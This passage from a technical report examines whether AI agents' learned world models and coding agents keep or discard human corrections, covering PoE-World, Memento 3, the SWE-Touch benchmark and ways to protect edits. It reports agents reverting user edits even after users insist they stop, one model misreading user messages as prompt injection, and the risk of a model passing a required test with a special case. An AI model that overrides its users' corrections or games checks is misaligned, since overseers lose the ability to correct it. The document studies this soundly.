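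The derivative of this objective at a weight of zero gives the break-even point. If the fitting finds the best weights, an expert $p$ that a person has added gets a positive weight only if

$$G=\sum_t\Bigl(\log p(x_t\mid h_t)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\bigl[\log p(x\mid h_t)\bigr]\Bigr)>1$$

Here $x_t$ is the observed value of the feature that the expert predicts, $h_t$ is the history up to that point, and $P$ is the combined prediction of the other experts, fitted without this one. The sum compares how well the expert predicts what happened with how well it would predict if the other experts were right.

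PoE-World deletes an expert at the next refit if its condition has never held, because such an expert gives every value the same probability and so has $G=0$. For example, it would delete an expert which predicts that the door stays locked when the agent has no key, if the agent has never tried to open the door without one. The expert would be gone before any evidence for it arrived, and the language model would have to propose it again. WorldCoder would keep the same correction, at least until a later rewrite. PoE-World also deletes an expert that the records mostly contradict, because $G$ is then negative.

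A correct expert survives if it adds something the others don't already predict. Suppose a feature has two possible values, the person's expert gives the true one a probability of 0.9, and the other experts give it a probability of $q$. Each frame in which the expert's condition holds then adds $(1-q)\ln 9$ to $G$:

| Probability the other experts give the true value | Added per frame | Frames needed |
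|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.022 | 46 |

A correction therefore lasts most easily where the old model was unsure or wrong and the agent has already seen the relevant situation.

### One belief in two files

Some agents store the same belief in more than one place. In TheoryCoder, both the PDDL operator for opening a door and the Python transition function can require a key, so a person who corrects one copy may leave the other wrong.

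Memento 3, from October 2026, keeps two copies of its world model: a prose rulebook, `world_model.md`, and a Python program, `world_model_engine.py`, which the language model writes from the rulebook. The planner runs only the Python. After new observations, the language model keeps both files, revises the rulebook and then the code, or repairs only the code. A change in the agent's beliefs has to go into the rulebook first. The system accepts the result if the language model judges the code faithful to the rulebook and the code reproduces every recorded screen exactly.

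Suppose the rulebook contains the sentence "Unlock opens any door next to the player", and a person wants to add that this requires a key. The algorithm implies the following:

| File the person edits | Effect on the next plan | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Only the code | The planner requires the key | The code no longer matches the rulebook, so a revision will probably remove the edit |
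| Only the rulebook | None until the language model updates the code | The edit lasts if the language model changes the code to match, but it could change the rulebook back |
| Both | The planner requires the key | The two files agree, so the edit lasts until new evidence or a simplification removes it |

The person must edit the rulebook to make a lasting change. Editing the code as well makes the change take effect immediately. If the rulebook doesn't mention how unlocking works, an edit to the code alone can pass the check, because the rulebook is allowed to leave details open. But the language model may then drop the edit in its next revision, because the rulebook doesn't require it.

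Even a rulebook entry can be deleted. Memento 3 favours the shortest combination of rulebook and code that passes both checks. Taken literally, this preference favours deleting a rule about a situation that has never occurred, because the rule adds length without improving any recorded prediction. In practice, a language model makes the choice, and the rulebook can hold unresolved hypotheses. In one game, the first version of the rulebook listed two competing ideas about the orientation of symbols before the agent had taken any action. A person could enter an untested correction in the same way.

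Memento 3 saves both files in Git, a version-control system, after every iteration. A person could use this history to find the revision that removed their edit, then restore the edit. The agent can also restore old versions, including those from before the edit.

Zhao and colleagues compared versions with and without the rulebook on three games, with one run each, but did not test human edits. All the runs earned the maximum score, but those with the rulebook took 617 actions in total, compared with 677 without it. In another game, the agent kept two pairs of rulebook and code and took 597 actions instead of 899. With two pairs, however, a person would have to correct up to four copies of a belief.

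### Coding agents whose users change the files

SWE-Touch, from August 2026, tested how language models treat a user's edits while repairing software. Such edits are common. Users changed the code in 59% of the real coding sessions collected in SWE-chat.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests. When an agent read or changed the relevant code, a simulated user edited that code and sent a message defending the edit. This happened up to three times per run, and by the third message the user insisted that the agent stop reverting the change. A separate coding agent had written the edits to look plausible but conflict with the task, and they changed seven lines on average. In the eight tasks with no suitable edit, agents received only the messages.

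The edits lowered the share of solved tasks by 7.7 percentage points on average over three runs. The last column of this table covers runs that failed with the edits although the model had solved the task without them. It gives the share in which the agent had changed or removed the user's edit:

| Model | Solved without edits | Solved with edits | Edit changed or removed in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
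| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 52.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 49.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 18.0% |

Models that challenged the edits more often tended to lose less. The interruption itself did little harm. When the user instead made a small edit that helped with the task, the average result for seven models changed by 0.1 points, compared with a loss of 7.2 points for the same models with the conflicting edits.

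Tan and colleagues examined 90 runs, ten per model, to see how agents responded to the last edit. In 64 runs (71.1%), the agent removed the edit, replaced it or worked against it, and 18 of these runs still failed. In 25 (27.8%), the agent kept the edit or built on it. The remaining run fit neither group. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of solved and failed runs, so these percentages don't show how often each response usually occurs.

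In the study, 526 runs failed with the user's edits although the model had solved the task without them. The user's conflicting code was still active at the end of 63.3% of these runs. This percentage leaves out all other runs, so it is not the share of all user edits that agents kept. Because the edits conflicted with the task, undoing them was often right.

An edit can also stay in the code after the agent rejects it. In one Django task, Claude Opus 4.8 treated the user's messages as an attempt to inject false instructions. It wrote its own fix but left three copies of the user's code in the file, and the task failed.

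These results make it plausible that a language model would remove a correction that conflicts with an agent's records, even if the person insists on it. They are weaker evidence about correct edits, because for the helpful edits Tan and colleagues report how many tasks the agents solved but not how often the agents kept the edits. The study also used simulated users and did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

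### Ways to protect an edit

The simplest protection is a locked rule. The software around the language model can store the rule in a file that the model can't change, and apply it before the learned program:

```python
def predict(state, action):
    if action == "unlock" and not state["holding"]:
        return dict(state)                # locked rule: nothing changes
    return transition(state, action)      # the model may rewrite this
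```

No rewrite can remove this rule, even if it is false. Suppose the agent opens a door without a key. If WorldCoder checked `predict` against its records, no program could satisfy the fit condition, and WorldCoder would start another fruitless search before every action. Twin's agent might be unable to move.

A required test leaves the language model free to rewrite the code as long as the tested prediction stays the same. Here the test would check that the door stays locked when the agent tries it with empty hands. Zeng and colleagues already use recorded steps this way in Schema's history check. But a test protects only the cases it covers, so the language model could pass it by adding a special case for one square. The test also needs to be stored where the language model can't edit it.

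Adding an example to the replay buffer has a similar effect, but WorldCoder would treat the example as real experience. If the example is false and the agent later records the true outcome for the same state and action, no program can fit both.

In PoE-World, the example would be one frame among many, but it could keep the person's expert about the key from being removed. If the other experts gave "still locked" a probability of 10%, the example would add 0.9 × ln 9 ≈ 1.98 to $G$, which is above the threshold of 1. Later records could outweigh a false example.

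A hard constraint excludes certain predictions, whatever the rest of the program computes. PoE-World's own constraints would do little to protect a human correction. The system deletes any constraint that contradicts the observations or explains less than 1% of them, so a constraint about a rare event would be lost. Because a predicted scene has to satisfy only one of the constraints, adding another can only allow more scenes. Piriyakulkij and colleagues expect that requiring scenes to satisfy every constraint would suit the real world better.

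Each kind of protection has a cost when the rule is wrong from the start or becomes wrong later:

| Protection | If the person is wrong | If the environment changes |
|---|---|---|
| Locked rule | The program may never fit the records | Someone has to unlock and change the rule |
| Required test | The language model may write a special case to pass it | Someone has to update the test |
| Added example | It can block WorldCoder, while PoE-World can outweigh it | Someone has to remove or label the example |
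| Permanent hard constraint | The program can't predict some real outcomes | Someone has to remove the constraint |

A protected rule can also become false without causing a wrong prediction. If a new door opens without a key but the rule still requires one, the agent fetches the key each time and takes nine actions when six would be enough.

It would help to store each protected edit with a reason, the author's name and the environments it applies to. If a record later contradicts the edit, the agent could stop and ask that person whether the edit was wrong or the lock has changed. Tan and colleagues suggest training coding agents to ask for clarification when needed, but have not tested this.
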